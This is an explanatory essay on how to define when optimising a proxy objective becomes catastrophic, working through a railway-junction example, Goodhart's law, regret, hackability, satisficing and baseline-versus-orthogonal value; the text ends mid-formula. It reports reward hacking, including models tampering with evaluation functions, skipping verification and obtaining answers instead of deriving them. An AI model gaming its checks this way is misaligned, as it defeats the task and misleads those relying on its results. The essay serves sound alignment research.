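# When an optimised proxy counts as catastrophic: thresholds on expected true utility, bounded loss and satisficing

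## What goes wrong when a proxy is optimised, and why is "worse than the best" not yet a catastrophe?

The designers of an AI system rarely manage to write down everything they want from it. The true utility of an outcome is the value the designers place on it. The system cannot observe this directly, so it works from a proxy, a measurable objective that stands in for true utility. The proxy might be the number of tests a program passes, the points in a game, or the score that a model trained on human ratings gives to an answer. A higher score usually goes with a better result, but sometimes a system finds a way to raise the score that leaves the result no better or makes it worse. Researchers call this reward hacking, because in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the score is called the "reward".

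Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the course, and universities that rejected their best-qualified applicants to look selective. They also cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who hand-built proxies for several simulated environments and saw reward hacking in five of nine settings. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 frontier models multi-step tasks that allowed shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the functions that evaluate the work, and recorded six categories of exploit. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, found that models often obtain the answers to hard programming problems instead of deriving them.

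Still, a boat going in circles is a nuisance only to the people who trained it. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, observe that most examples of reward hacking in the literature are benign, and that designers can typically fix them by changing the objective. Anyone worried about catastrophe therefore needs a way to say which failures would be catastrophic, and the standard vocabulary is poor at this.

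### Goodhart's law

The general idea is older than the AI research. Writing about monetary policy in 1975, the economist Charles Goodhart said that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) quotes the popular version at the start: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure".

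Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate four ways in which this can happen:

- Regressional: whoever selects for a high proxy score also selects for the error in the proxy, as a basketball team would if it drafted players on height alone.
- Extremal: selection pushes the world into unusual conditions, where the relation between proxy and goal that held in ordinary conditions no longer holds.
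- Causal: the person using the proxy intervenes in a way that breaks its link to the goal, as a teacher does by changing the grades and leaving the pupils as ignorant as before.
- Adversarial: another agent with different goals exploits the proxy, as in the story (possibly only a story) of colonial India, where a reward for dead cobras led people to breed cobras.

All four describe how a proxy can diverge from a goal, but none specifies how much harm results. In the simplest regressional case, where the proxy is the goal plus random noise from a bell curve, the options with high scores are still better than average, though their true value is lower than their scores. Goodhart's law can therefore apply whether the result is mildly disappointing or disastrous.

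### A railway junction

In an example from *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026), an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. Each switch can send its train straight on (a) or make it turn (b), which gives four settings. People would like both trains to go straight, since turning takes longer. If both trains turn, they collide. The agent's proxy matches true utility on three settings and is badly wrong about the fourth.

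| Setting | What happens | True utility | Proxy score | Dispatchers' probability (assumed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| aa | Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.600 |
| ab | Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.250 |
| ba | Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.149 |
| bb | Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.001 |

For illustration, the last column is based on the assumption that human dispatchers have run the junction until now, mostly well, with a crash once in a thousand decisions. This assumption does not come from Cross and colleagues.

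A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and it may involve chance: "always set aa" is one, and so is the dispatchers' habit of choosing each setting with a certain probability. The expected value of a policy is the average of what it brings, with each outcome weighted by its probability. For the dispatchers the expected true utility is

0.600 × 0.9 + 0.250 × 0.7 + 0.149 × 0.4 + 0.001 × 0.0 = 0.7746.

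Their probabilities are also an example of a base distribution, which describes a trusted way of acting, such as what people do now, as probabilities over actions. An agent that maximises the proxy sets bb every time. It scores a perfect 1.0 on the proxy but crashes the trains, so its true utility is 0.

The example is uncomfortable because the proxy looks so good before it is optimised. The dispatchers' expected proxy score is 0.7756, a thousandth away from their expected true utility, and the correlation between proxy score and true utility over their choices is about 0.98. An engineer who checked the proxy against the junction's records would probably be very pleased with it. The proxy is wrong about only one setting, which almost never comes up until something starts searching for high scores. This is a small example of the extremal variant of Goodhart's law.

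How hard the system looks matters as well. Optimisation pressure is how strongly the choice of outcomes is shifted towards those that score highly on the proxy. Cross and colleagues represent it by a number k, and one of their examples of an optimiser, the Boltzmann optimiser, works as follows. Take the starting probability of each setting, multiply it by e raised to the power of k times the setting's proxy score, and rescale so that the probabilities again add up to 1. At k = 0 nothing changes. As k grows, probability drains towards the top-scoring setting. Starting from the assumed dispatchers, the arithmetic comes out like this:

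| k | Probability of a crash | Expected proxy score | Expected true utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.776 | 0.775 |
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.804 | 0.803 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.889 | 0.885 |
| 16 | 0.8% | 0.897 | 0.889 |
| 50 | 19.8% | 0.920 | 0.722 |
| 100 | 97.3% | 0.997 | 0.024 |

The proxy score rises with each row of the table. True utility also rises at first, because moderate pressure mostly moves probability from the slow settings to aa, but it peaks at around k = 16, before the crash begins to dominate. Skalse and colleagues describe the same pattern in trained systems, where both quantities rise together until true utility collapses while the proxy keeps rising. The question is where, between the fourth row and the last, the dispatcher goes from imperfect to catastrophic.

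### Regret

Reinforcement learning theorists usually measure a policy by its regret, which is how far its expected true utility falls short of the best attainable. The best attainable at the junction is 0.9, so the regret is 0.1254 for the dispatchers, 0.5 for a policy of always setting ba, and 0.9 for the proxy maximiser.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) objects that results stated in this form cannot separate beneficial outcomes from detrimental ones. A policy can fall short of the best and still clearly improve on what people had before. For example, the agent at k = 1 has a regret of almost 0.1 but does better than the dispatchers it would replace.

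The same regret can mean ruin in one situation and a minor loss in another, because regret depends on the best attainable value as well as on what the policy achieves. Within one fixed junction, regret is 0.9 minus expected true utility, so a limit on one is a limit on the other. The ruinous policy has the largest regret there, and a large enough regret does mean ruin. But the best attainable value can change. Suppose that engineering work slows every route, so that the best available setting is worth only 0.5, while a crash is still worth 0. Crashing the trains on that day has a regret of 0.5, the same as always setting ba on an ordinary day, when the only consequence is a late train.

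Some researchers rescale regret by dividing it by the distance between the best and worst attainable values. Marklund and colleagues give work by Fluri and colleagues on learned reward functions as an example. This handles the day of engineering work, since the crash now scores 1, the maximum. But it makes the verdict depend on the worst available option. If the ordinary junction also had the option of derailing a chemical train into the town, with a true utility of −9, the crash would count as a shortfall of only 9 per cent of the range, although it would kill just as many people. Marklund and colleagues also think the worst case is the wrong baseline, because it represents a capable agent that wants to do harm. The main worry about AI is an agent that pursues something else and does harm as a by-product.

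### Hackability

Skalse and colleagues base their definition of hackability on how the proxy relates to the true utility, rather than on the result of optimisation. The two are hackable if one policy has a higher expected proxy score than another but a lower expected true utility. If no such pair of policies exists, raising the expected proxy score can never lower expected true utility, so optimisation is safe however it proceeds.

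Their example is a robot that cleans a house with three rooms, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom, the pair of proxy and true value is unhackable, because switching to a choice of rooms with a higher proxy score never lowers the true value. If the proxy counts only the attic, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone has a higher proxy score than cleaning the other two rooms but a lower true value.

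The junction proxy is also hackable, because it ranks bb above aa. The definition puts it in the same class as the robot's proxy, even though the robot's mistake leaves at worst two rooms dirty and the junction's mistake crashes two trains. A proxy is hackable if it puts any pair of policies in the wrong order, however small the difference between them and however unlikely the system is to reach either.

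The condition is also very easy to meet. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the system may use any policy, including randomised ones, a pair is unhackable only if the proxy ranks all policies exactly as true utility does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same value. (If the system can only choose from a finite list of policies, less trivial unhackable pairs always exist.) The junction shows why randomness matters. Suppose a new proxy scores aa at 0.9, ab at 0.5, ba at 0.4 and bb at 0.0, which puts the four settings in the right order and whose only error is to undervalue ab. Always setting ab has a true utility of 0.7 and a proxy score of 0.5. Setting aa seven times in ten and crashing the trains with bb the other three scores 0.63 on both. The second policy has the higher proxy score but the lower true utility, so the pair is hackable. Yet an agent that maximises this proxy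 sets aa every time, which is the best possible policy.

Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and note that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking. As one fix, they suggest ignoring misranked pairs whose true values differ by less than some margin. That would help with trivial cases, but two policies could differ by more than the margin even if one is excellent and the other tolerable.

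Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, conclude that a definition of hacking needs a threshold on true reward. Everyone agrees that a language model trained against a learned score has hacked it if the model ends up producing nonsense, but the case is much less clear if its answers are mediocre. They set the threshold at the performance of a base policy, the trusted behaviour under which the proxy and the true reward were correlated in the first place. At the junction, that threshold is the dispatchers' 0.7746.

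This threshold marks the point at which deployment has made things worse. It does not mark ruin, nor did Laidlaw and colleagues intend it to. An agent that always sets ab gets 0.7 and falls on the wrong side of the threshold, as does the agent that crashes every train. Marklund and colleagues make the general point that a single reference value gives no scale for measuring how bad an outcome is.

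### Three places to draw the line

Researchers have set the threshold for catastrophe in three different places. The most direct is a floor on expected true utility, a level τ at or below which performance counts as catastrophic, regardless of how good the best setting was. With a floor of 0.3, for example, the agent that always sets ba is slow but acceptable, and the proxy maximiser is catastrophic.

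A bounded-loss criterion instead requires expected loss to stay below a stated limit, usually a multiple of the expected loss under the base distribution, which represents the trusted way of acting. If only crashes count as losses, the dispatchers have one per thousand decisions, so a limit of ten times that rate would allow one per hundred. Quantilisers, which sample from the better-scoring part of the base distribution, are designed to provide this kind of guarantee.

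Satisficing sets a threshold on the proxy, the only quantity the system can observe. Any option that scores at or above the threshold is good enough, and the system may stop searching when it finds one. With a required score of 0.7, the acceptable settings at the junction are aa, ab and bb. These include the crash, so whether the trains arrive depends on how the agent chooses among them.

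## How does a threshold on expected true utility define catastrophe?

A floor on expected true utility is easy to apply to a single policy, but Cross and colleagues apply it to the proxy itself. Their definition concerns the expected true utility that remains as an agent pursues the proxy under increasing optimisation pressure. An agent can pursue a proxy in many ways, so they first set conditions that any such way must meet.

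### What counts as an optimiser

An optimiser, in their sense, is a rule with three inputs: a starting distribution over outcomes, a proxy, and an amount of pressure k. Its output is a new distribution over outcomes. True utility is not among the inputs. The rule must have four properties:

1. At k = 0 the output is the starting distribution, unchanged.
2. As k rises, the expected proxy score never falls.
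3. As k grows without limit, probability concentrates on high scores: for any level short of the highest possible score, the chance of scoring above that level tends to 1.
4. As k grows without limit, the expected proxy score tends to the highest possible score.

Property 1 excludes any rule that crashes the trains before anyone has asked it to optimise anything. Property 2 excludes any search whose proxy score falls as k rises, which makes k a sensible measure of optimisation pressure. Real searches do not always satisfy Property 2. Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that the best attainable proxy score cannot fall when a system is allowed to move further from its starting behaviour, but that a practical search may still get worse from one step to the next.

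Properties 3 and 4 rule out a search that gets stuck. Suppose an agent at the junction flips one switch at a time, always choosing the flip that gives the higher score, and stops when neither flip would raise it. From aa, either flip lowers the score, so the agent stays there. From ab or ba, the best flip leads to the crash. Starting from the dispatchers' habits, this agent ends at aa 60 per cent of the time and crashes the trains the other 40 per cent, however long it runs. Its expected proxy score stops at 0.94, short of the maximum of 1.0, so it is not an optimiser in this sense, even though it is dangerous.

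Properties 3 and 4 are equivalent for bounded scores. Suppose scores range from 0 to a maximum of 1. If the expected score is 1 − δ, the chance of scoring 1 − ε or less is at most δ/ε, because every such outcome falls short of 1 by at least ε. For any fixed ε > 0, this chance tends to 0 as δ does, so property 3 follows from property 4. Conversely, if the chance of scoring above 1 − ε is q, the expected score is at least q(1 − ε), which approaches 1 − ε as q tends to 1. Since ε can be arbitrarily small, the expected score tends to 1, so property 4 follows from property 3.

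When scores are unbounded, an agent can have property 4 without property 3. For example, an agent might score k² with probability 1/k and 0 otherwise. Its expected score is k, which grows without limit as k increases, but at high k the agent almost certainly scores 0.

Philosophers disagree about whether such gambles can be reasonable, and Cross and colleagues mention this dispute when they explain property 3. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, defines Fanaticism as the claim that, for any tiny probability and any modest value, some prize is large enough that a chance of winning it with that probability is better than getting the modest value for certain. He accepts that the claim is counterintuitive but defends it, partly because people who reject it must let their choices depend on remote events that those choices cannot affect. A bounded utility function can avoid Fanaticism,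 but Wilkinson thinks it then faces the same objections. Cross and colleagues do not need to settle the dispute because the settings they go on to analyse have bounded values.

### Two optimisers

The Boltzmann optimiser, the source of the junction figures so far, has this formula:

P_k(x) = p(x) · e^(k·g(x)) / Z_k

Here p(x) is the starting probability of outcome x, g(x) is its proxy score, and Z_k is the sum of p(y) · e^(k·g(y)) over all outcomes y. If one outcome scores higher than another by d, the ratio of its probability to the other's is multiplied by e^(k·d), which grows without limit as k increases, even if d is small.

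The formula also describes an idealised version of how developers train language models. They reward the model for a high proxy score but subtract a penalty for moving away from its starting behaviour. They measure the movement by KL divergence, which for a policy π and a starting distribution p is the average of log(π(x)/p(x)) over the outcomes that π produces. Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, note that the exact solution to this problem is the starting distribution tilted exponentially by the proxy, which is the Boltzmann formula. Writing D for KL divergence, and E for the expected proxy score of π, a substitution shows why:

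E − D(π, p)/k = log(Z_k)/k − D(π, P_k)/k

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second reaches its minimum of zero when π equals P_k, so P_k is the best policy under a penalty of weight 1/k. Halving this weight doubles the pressure k.

Best-of-n sampling, another optimiser, draws n outcomes from the starting distribution and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, so n = 1 means no pressure. At the junction, it crashes the trains if any of the n draws is a crash, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Expected true utility peaks at 0.894 with n = 6, then falls to 0.814 with n = 100 and 0.331 with n = 1,000.

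Both rules can only move probability among outcomes that have some probability in the starting distribution. If the dispatchers had never crashed and never would, bb would start at probability 0 and stay there, and both rules would lack properties 3 and 4. The rules count as optimisers only when the best-scoring outcomes have some starting probability, however small. Language models can easily meet this condition in theory because, as Wahi explains, a standard model gives every permitted text some probability, though it may be far too low for the text to appear in any practical number of samples.

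### The definition

With optimisers in place, the definition is short. A proxy is catastrophic at threshold τ if, for every starting distribution and every optimiser,

lim sup (as k → ∞) of expected true utility ≤ τ.

The threshold τ can take any value from the lowest possible true utility up to, but not including, the highest. When τ is the lowest possible value, Cross and colleagues call the proxy simply "catastrophic".

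The limit superior is the highest value that a quantity keeps coming arbitrarily close to as k grows. An ordinary limit may not exist, because an optimiser can keep switching between outcomes with equal proxy scores. If expected true utility swings endlessly between 0.2 and 0.8, its limit superior is 0.8, so the proxy is not catastrophic at a threshold of 0.3, even though expected true utility repeatedly falls below 0.3. If the limit superior is at most τ, then for any positive margin, expected true utility eventually stays below τ plus that margin, but it may never fall to τ itself. At the junction, for example, the Boltzmann optimiser keeps a small probability on aa at every finite k, so expected true utility approaches 0 without reaching it.

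The definition covers every starting distribution, so whether a proxy counts as catastrophic does not depend on past behaviour. Suppose the proxy gave aa a score of 1.0, the same as the crash, bb. The Boltzmann optimiser preserves the ratio between tied outcomes, and the dispatchers chose aa 600 times as often as bb, so expected true utility would settle near 0.899. If they had instead chosen bb 600 times as often as aa, it would settle near 0.001. The tied proxy does not count as catastrophic at a threshold of, say, 0.3, because expected true utility stays above the threshold in the first case.

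The condition "every optimiser" is just as demanding. With the same tied proxy, one optimiser could break the tie in favour of aa and another in favour of bb, giving a true utility of 0.9 or 0 respectively. Cross and colleagues acknowledge that their definition leaves out the many imperfect proxies like this one, which are harmful under some optimisers and not under others. They suggest thinking of the designers as free to choose the optimiser, which ought to help them. If the proxy is still catastrophic, no choice of optimiser will prevent catastrophe in the limit. A proof that a proxy is catastrophic is therefore a strong result, but a proof that it is not is much less reassuring, because a proxy that falls outside the definition, such as the tied one, may still lead to a train crash.

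When there are only finitely many outcomes, both requirements reduce to a quick check of the outcomes with the highest proxy score. The proxy is catastrophic at τ exactly when all of these outcomes have a true utility of τ or less, because every optimiser eventually chooses among them and, for each one, some optimiser settles on it. In the original example, only the crash has the highest proxy score and its true utility is 0, so the proxy is catastrophic at the lowest possible threshold. The proxy that merely undervalued ab gives aa the highest score, so it is not catastrophic at any threshold, although it is hackable in the sense of Skalse and colleagues.

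A lower τ means a worse catastrophe. Any proxy that is catastrophic at 0.1 is also catastrophic at 0.3, but the reverse need not hold. In the limit, an optimiser of a catastrophic proxy has a regret of at least the highest possible true utility minus τ. At the junction, a proxy that is catastrophic at 0.3 leaves a regret of at least 0.6. Cross and colleagues keep τ as a free parameter, so the definition can be applied before anyone has decided how low expected true utility must be to count as catastrophic.

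The label "catastrophic" applies to an objective rather than to any particular deployed system. An agent that pursues the junction proxy at k = 10 has an expected true utility of 0.885, well above the dispatchers, but its proxy is still catastrophic. An agent with a perfect proxy and a faulty switch motor could wreck trains every day without its proxy being catastrophic at any threshold. Judging a deployed system requires comparing its own expected true utility with the floor.

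### An earlier threshold

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) had already put a threshold on true utility under unlimited optimisation. In its model, the state of the world is a list of quantities that people care about, and the proxy depends on only some of them. A robot changes the state continuously, within feasible limits, so that the proxy either reaches its highest possible value or grows without bound. The paper calls the problem u-costly if every such path of changes brings true utility down to u or below.

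The difference between Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's wording and that of Cross and colleagues matters when a path does not converge. If the robot's proxy score converges to its highest value, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell require true utility to converge to at most u. If the proxy score only returns to its highest value from time to time, they apply the threshold to the limit inferior of true utility, the lowest level it keeps returning to. A robot whose proxy score keeps fluctuating, and which repeatedly ruins and repairs the world, would satisfy this condition but not one on the limit superior.

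Their robot also follows a single path from a single initial state, whereas an optimiser turns one probability distribution into another. But they share the central idea that a proxy is costly when every way of fully optimising it leads to the bad result. Their main example is a content recommendation system whose proxy includes advertising revenue and engagement quality but omits diversity and community well-being. True utility rises at first, levels off and then falls, and the same thing eventually happens with any other pair of the four quantities as the proxy.

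### How much pressure does it take?

At the junction, the pressure at which true utility falls depends on details that are not part of the definition. The table shows expected true utility under the Boltzmann optimiser, with the original dispatchers in the first column of results. The second column is for more careful dispatchers, who crash once in a million decisions instead of once in a thousand and set aa in the decisions where the original dispatchers would otherwise have crashed. The last column uses the original dispatchers but lowers the proxy's score for the crash from 1.0 to 0.91, still just above the 0.9 for aa.

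| k | Original example | Crashes once in a million at the start | Proxy scores the crash at 0.91 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.775 |
| 10 | 0.885 | 0.889 | 0.887 |
| 20 | 0.888 | 0.898 | 0.897 |
| 50 | 0.722 | 0.900 | 0.898 |
| 70 | 0.318 | 0.898 | 0.897 |
| 100 | 0.024 | 0.868 | 0.896 |
| 150 | 0.000 | 0.140 | 0.893 |
| 1,000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.024 |

At the lowest threshold, the definition counts all three cases as catastrophic, although they differ greatly in practice. In the original example, expected true utility drops below the dispatchers' level at about k = 46 and below a floor of 0.3 at about k = 71. It stays above 0.3 until about k = 140 with the more careful dispatchers, and until about k = 709 with the lower score for the crash. An engineer who ran the agent at k = 100 would get disastrous results in the first case but better results than the dispatchers' in the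 other two.

The value of k at which harm begins also depends on the optimiser. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores. Lowering the crash's score to 0.91 does not affect the result, because the crash still ranks first, and expected true utility still falls to 0.331 with 1,000 samples.

Cross and colleagues focus on the limit because they worry about agents that improve themselves repeatedly, for which ever-growing pressure is a reasonable idealisation. For a system with a fixed penalty or a fixed number of samples, the more useful quantity is the pressure at which true utility starts to fall. Khalaf and colleagues call this the hacking threshold. It is a threshold on pressure, unlike τ, which is a threshold on true utility. At the junction, the hacking threshold is about k = 16 for the Boltzmann optimiser and n = 6 for best-of-n sampling. Passing it is not catastrophic in itself,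 since at k = 20 the agent does slightly worse than its best but still far better than the dispatchers.

Not every imperfect proxy has a hacking threshold. Wahi gives the simplest counterexample, a proxy that equals true utility plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the proxy still ranks outcomes correctly, so more optimisation pressure only helps. Khalaf and colleagues offer a theorem that, for a broad family of methods including best-of-n sampling and exponential tilting, true reward can follow only four patterns as pressure increases. It can rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. If that were right, designers could raise the pressure gradually, stop at the first sign of decline, and know that they had found the best setting.

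The theorem is stated for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but it fails for some of them. Adding a fifth setting to the junction gives a counterexample. The setting is a disused siding that works as well as sending both trains straight. Its true utility is 0.9, its proxy score is 1.1, and the dispatchers use it once in a billion decisions. Under the Boltzmann optimiser, expected true utility rises to 0.889 near k = 16, as before, then falls to about 0.04 near k = 100, where the trains crash 95 per cent of the time. By k = 200 the optimiser chooses the siding more often than the crash, and expected true utility is back up to 0.898. This peak followed by a trough fits none of the four patterns. Under the Boltzmann optimiser, a single peak is guaranteed if true utility rises to one high point and then only falls as the proxy score increases. The original junction meets this narrower condition.

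The siding also shows a weakness in judging a proxy by its limit alone. The siding has the highest score and a true utility of 0.9, so the five-setting proxy is not catastrophic at any threshold. But an agent that pursued this proxy at k = 100 would crash the trains almost every time.

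## Where should the threshold be set?

A floor on expected true utility needs a number, and Cross and colleagues leave that choice open. Stefánsson's *Catastrophic Risk* discusses a definition by the philosopher Martin Peterson, which counts an outcome as catastrophic for someone if its utility for them is at or below some number n, but gives no rule for choosing n. The right number depends on whose utility is in question. A train accident at Kaprun that killed 155 people was a catastrophe for Austria but not for the world. The right number also depends on what counts as one outcome. If 155 people die in a hundred road accidents over four months, each accident may be above n on its own, but the deaths taken together may fall below it, for instance if they all follow from one decision to raise the speed limit.

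A bare number is also a poor threshold because utility has no natural unit or zero. Doubling every utility at the junction, or adding 1 to each, leaves people's preferences among settings and gambles unchanged, but it can change whether expected true utility falls below a fixed threshold. If the utilities are doubled and the proxy is unchanged, expected true utility under the Boltzmann optimiser falls below 0.3 at about k = 80 instead of k = 71. If 1 is added to each utility, even a crash has utility 1, so nothing can count as catastrophic at a threshold of 0.3.

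Cross and colleagues avoid this by fixing the scale in advance. For finite worlds, 0 stands for the worst imaginable outcome and 1 for the best. For continuous worlds, they rescale true utility so that the worst state has value 0 and the best has value 1. A threshold of 0.3 then means three tenths of the way from the worst to the best. This makes the number meaningful, but only relative to those two reference points, and other reference points would give other verdicts.

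### Candidate reference points

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) also uses the best attainable value, the reference point for regret. Goodhart's law holds there in a "weak" form when optimising the proxy keeps the expected value of the goal below some level short of its maximum. Proxies whose optimisation ends at ab (0.7) or ba (0.4) both meet this condition. Stefánsson mentions variants of Peterson's definition that measure distance from the best available utility or expected utility. Like regret, these variants depend on what else was possible, so if engineers open a new route worth 5 and the dispatchers carry on as before, the missed opportunity can count as a catastrophe.

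If outcomes are measured from the worst attainable value, one terrible option, such as derailing the chemical train, can make ordinary disasters look mild. Marklund and colleagues object to this baseline using the example of people who cut down a rainforest. The logging is a catastrophe for the animals, but they would presumably be far worse off if people set out to torture them, so a scale that starts from deliberate torture understates the damage.

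A third candidate is the value of acting at random. Mnih and colleagues, who trained a system to play video games, scaled scores so that random play got 0 and a human got 1. But random actions do very different amounts of damage in different environments. Marklund and colleagues expect that an agent acting at random in the block-building computer game Minecraft would hardly affect the world. At the junction, an agent that picks a setting at random crashes the trains one time in four.

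Designers can also compare the agent with a reference policy, as Laidlaw and colleagues do when they define reward hacking, or with an agent that always delegates to a human. How informative the comparison is depends on the policy they choose. If the reference is an expert who always sets aa, even the dispatchers fall short of it.

The remaining option is to set the threshold at the value the world would have with no agent. Research on side effects has explored several versions of this idea. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, describe methods that subtract a penalty from an agent's reward according to how far the world has moved from a baseline state. One possible baseline is the state in which the agent started. However, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) points out that this baseline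 can penalise changes as harmless as the movement of a clock's hands, and *Low impact agency* (2023) warns that it gives the agent a reason to reverse changes that people make.

Another possible baseline is the state that would result if the agent did nothing. This suits a cleaning robot, but Lindner and colleagues observe that an agent driving a car on a motorway will probably crash if it does nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) acknowledges that this baseline does not penalise harm that would also happen under inaction. It suggests a better default, such as following the road, but adds that such a default is hard to define for tasks in general.

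Marklund and colleagues use as their baseline the value that results if nobody deploys the agent, so the human keeps driving the car and the dispatchers at the junction keep their jobs. They use this baseline only to judge performance, and it does not enter the agent's reward. Penalising an agent for differing from a baseline can produce odd behaviour. In one example that Lindner and colleagues discuss, an agent earns a reward for lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls, then puts it back because a world with an intact vase differs from the baseline. Comparing values creates no such incentive, because the intact vase makes the world better than the baseline.

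The value obtained with no agent separates help from harm, but harm includes minor accidents, such as a robot knocking over a vase. A definition of catastrophe needs a second, lower reference point to separate a broken vase from a ruined city.

### Baseline value and orthogonal value

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* supplies the second point. Marklund and colleagues describe the world as a sequence of states, which they call a trajectory. The true reward function r* gives each state a number that reflects the designer's preferences. The return of a trajectory is the sum of these rewards, with later ones discounted:

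return = r*(s₁) + γ·r*(s₂) + γ²·r*(s₃) + …

The discount factor γ is at least 0 and less than 1. In this setting, true utility is the return under r*.

- Baseline value, V∅, is the expected return of the trajectory that unfolds if nobody deploys the agent.
- Orthogonal value, V⊥, is the expected return of a random trajectory that is statistically independent of r* and has the simplest distribution. "Simplest" means that the shortest computer program can specify it, with ties broken alphabetically.
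- For any η from 0 to 1, performance V is η-catastrophic if V ≤ η·V⊥ + (1 − η)·V∅.

The right-hand side of the rule is the threshold τ. It can also be written as V∅ − η·(V∅ − V⊥), which makes η the fraction of the distance from baseline value down to orthogonal value that has been lost. At η = 0 the threshold is baseline value, and at η = 1 it is orthogonal value. (Cross and colleagues use the same letter for the threshold itself.)

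Orthogonal value makes sense as a threshold because the world people live in is unusually well suited to them. Marklund and colleagues give three reasons why the baseline trajectory carries information about what the designer wants. Past human activity has improved the world, further activity will probably keep improving it, and evolution has fitted human preferences to the environment, so that people want oxygen and there is oxygen to breathe. An orthogonal trajectory has none of these advantages. It contains no cities that people built for themselves, and it has breathable air only by luck. An agent that reduces the world to orthogonal value has in effect undone everything that made the world suit its inhabitants, though deliberately tormenting them would be worse.

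### Whose uncertainty?

"Independent of r*" makes sense only if r* is uncertain, so the definition needs a prior, a probability distribution over possible preferences, starting states and ways the world might work. Marklund and colleagues take this to be the designer's prior. Some of the designer's uncertainty is empirical, since nobody knows exactly how the world works. The rest, including all the uncertainty about r*, is what they call specification uncertainty. They assume that the designer could, given enough time, write out their own preferences as a computer program, but does not know beforehand which program it will be.

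Marklund and colleagues judge the agent by the designer's uncertainty, and allow that a third party's would also do. Many earlier papers instead treat the prior as the agent's beliefs. But the designer chooses the beliefs built into the agent, so they are part of what is being evaluated, and an agent with absurd beliefs could look excellent when judged by them.

V therefore describes a way of making agents rather than any finished agent. It averages over all the preferences the designer might have and all the agents that might result.

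The junction example shows why orthogonal value has to be defined from the position of someone who has not yet said what they want, so that the true utility is still uncertain. If the designer knew every true utility in the table, r* would be a constant. Every trajectory would then be independent of it, and orthogonal value would simply be the value of the simplest trajectory. That would be 0.9, better than the dispatchers achieve, if "all switches straight" had the shortest program, and 0 if "all switches turned" did.

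### A city on a grid

Marklund and colleagues work through a toy example in which they can calculate both values. The world is a point on a 48 × 48 grid whose edges wrap around. One cell is the best place to be and another is the worst, and the designer's prior treats every cell as equally likely for either role. The reward at a cell s is

r*(s) = exp(−d₊²/2σ²) − exp(−d₋²/2σ²),

where d₊ and d₋ are the numbers of steps from s to the best and worst cells, and σ = 5 sets how quickly their influence fades. The reward is close to 1 near the best cell, close to −1 near the worst, and about 0 over most of the grid.

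In the model, human activity has already brought the world fairly close to the best cell. The starting point lies at random within a maximum distance drawn from a binomial distribution with 48 trials and success probability p = 0.2. This maximum averages 9.6 steps. If nobody deploys an agent, people keep improving the world, so at each time step it stays put with probability q = 0.2 and otherwise moves one step closer to the best cell. The discount factor is 0.9, so no trajectory can have a return above 10.

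The orthogonal value is exactly 0, whichever distribution is simplest. Under the prior, every cell is as likely to be near the best place as near the worst, so its expected reward is 0. A trajectory independent of r* therefore has an expected reward of 0 at every step. The baseline value is about 7.8. Staying at the starting point forever would give about 4.1 of this, and the expected later improvement adds the other 3.7.

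On these figures, an agent that freezes the world at its starting point destroys nothing that exists, but its performance is only 4.1. Its loss of 3.7 is 47 per cent of the distance down to orthogonal value, so by this definition stopping all progress is almost half as bad as wiping out everything people have gained. Someone who cares about the long run may accept this, but it is a broader idea of catastrophe than destruction, which the talk of "undoing" human achievements can obscure.

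### Twelve symbols

Marklund and colleagues admit that it is hard to see why falling from 7.8 to 0 on a grid of points should count as a disaster, so they give an example from Minecraft in which there is something to lose. A human player spends a long time building a city, and the designer then considers adding an AI player to help. The designer has an ideal city in mind, and detests another in which every building looks like a giant spider.

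Suppose the game world is a cube of 1,000 × 1,000 × 1,000 cells, each of which can hold any of 440 types of block. There are then 440 to the power of a billion possible arrangements. The uniform distribution makes all of them equally likely at every moment. Apart from the opening and closing code that every such program shares, specifying it in Python takes only 12 symbols, enough to write 1 divided by the number of arrangements. A world drawn from this distribution is a jumble of blocks with no parks or houses, and it is very unlikely to contain spider buildings either.

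Orthogonal value depends on the simplest distribution, which may be simpler than the uniform one. Marklund and colleagues therefore ask whether any program of 12 symbols or fewer could avoid catastrophe. They think this very unlikely, because the program would have to describe features the designer wants, and describing a fine city takes more than 12 symbols. For the same reason, such a program could not reliably produce the detested city. Orthogonal value should therefore be far below the value of the human city and far above that of the spiders.

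"Everything stays as it is" also takes very few symbols and would preserve the city, but independence rules it out. The present city reflects what the designer wants, so a trajectory that starts from it carries information about r*.

The argument about 12 symbols is informal, but a theorem supports its general direction. Let C(x) be the length of the shortest program that outputs x, and let C(d) be the length of the shortest program for a distribution d. If the programming language has N symbols, the probability of x under d is at most

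N^−(C(x) − C(d) − 2·log C(d) − c),

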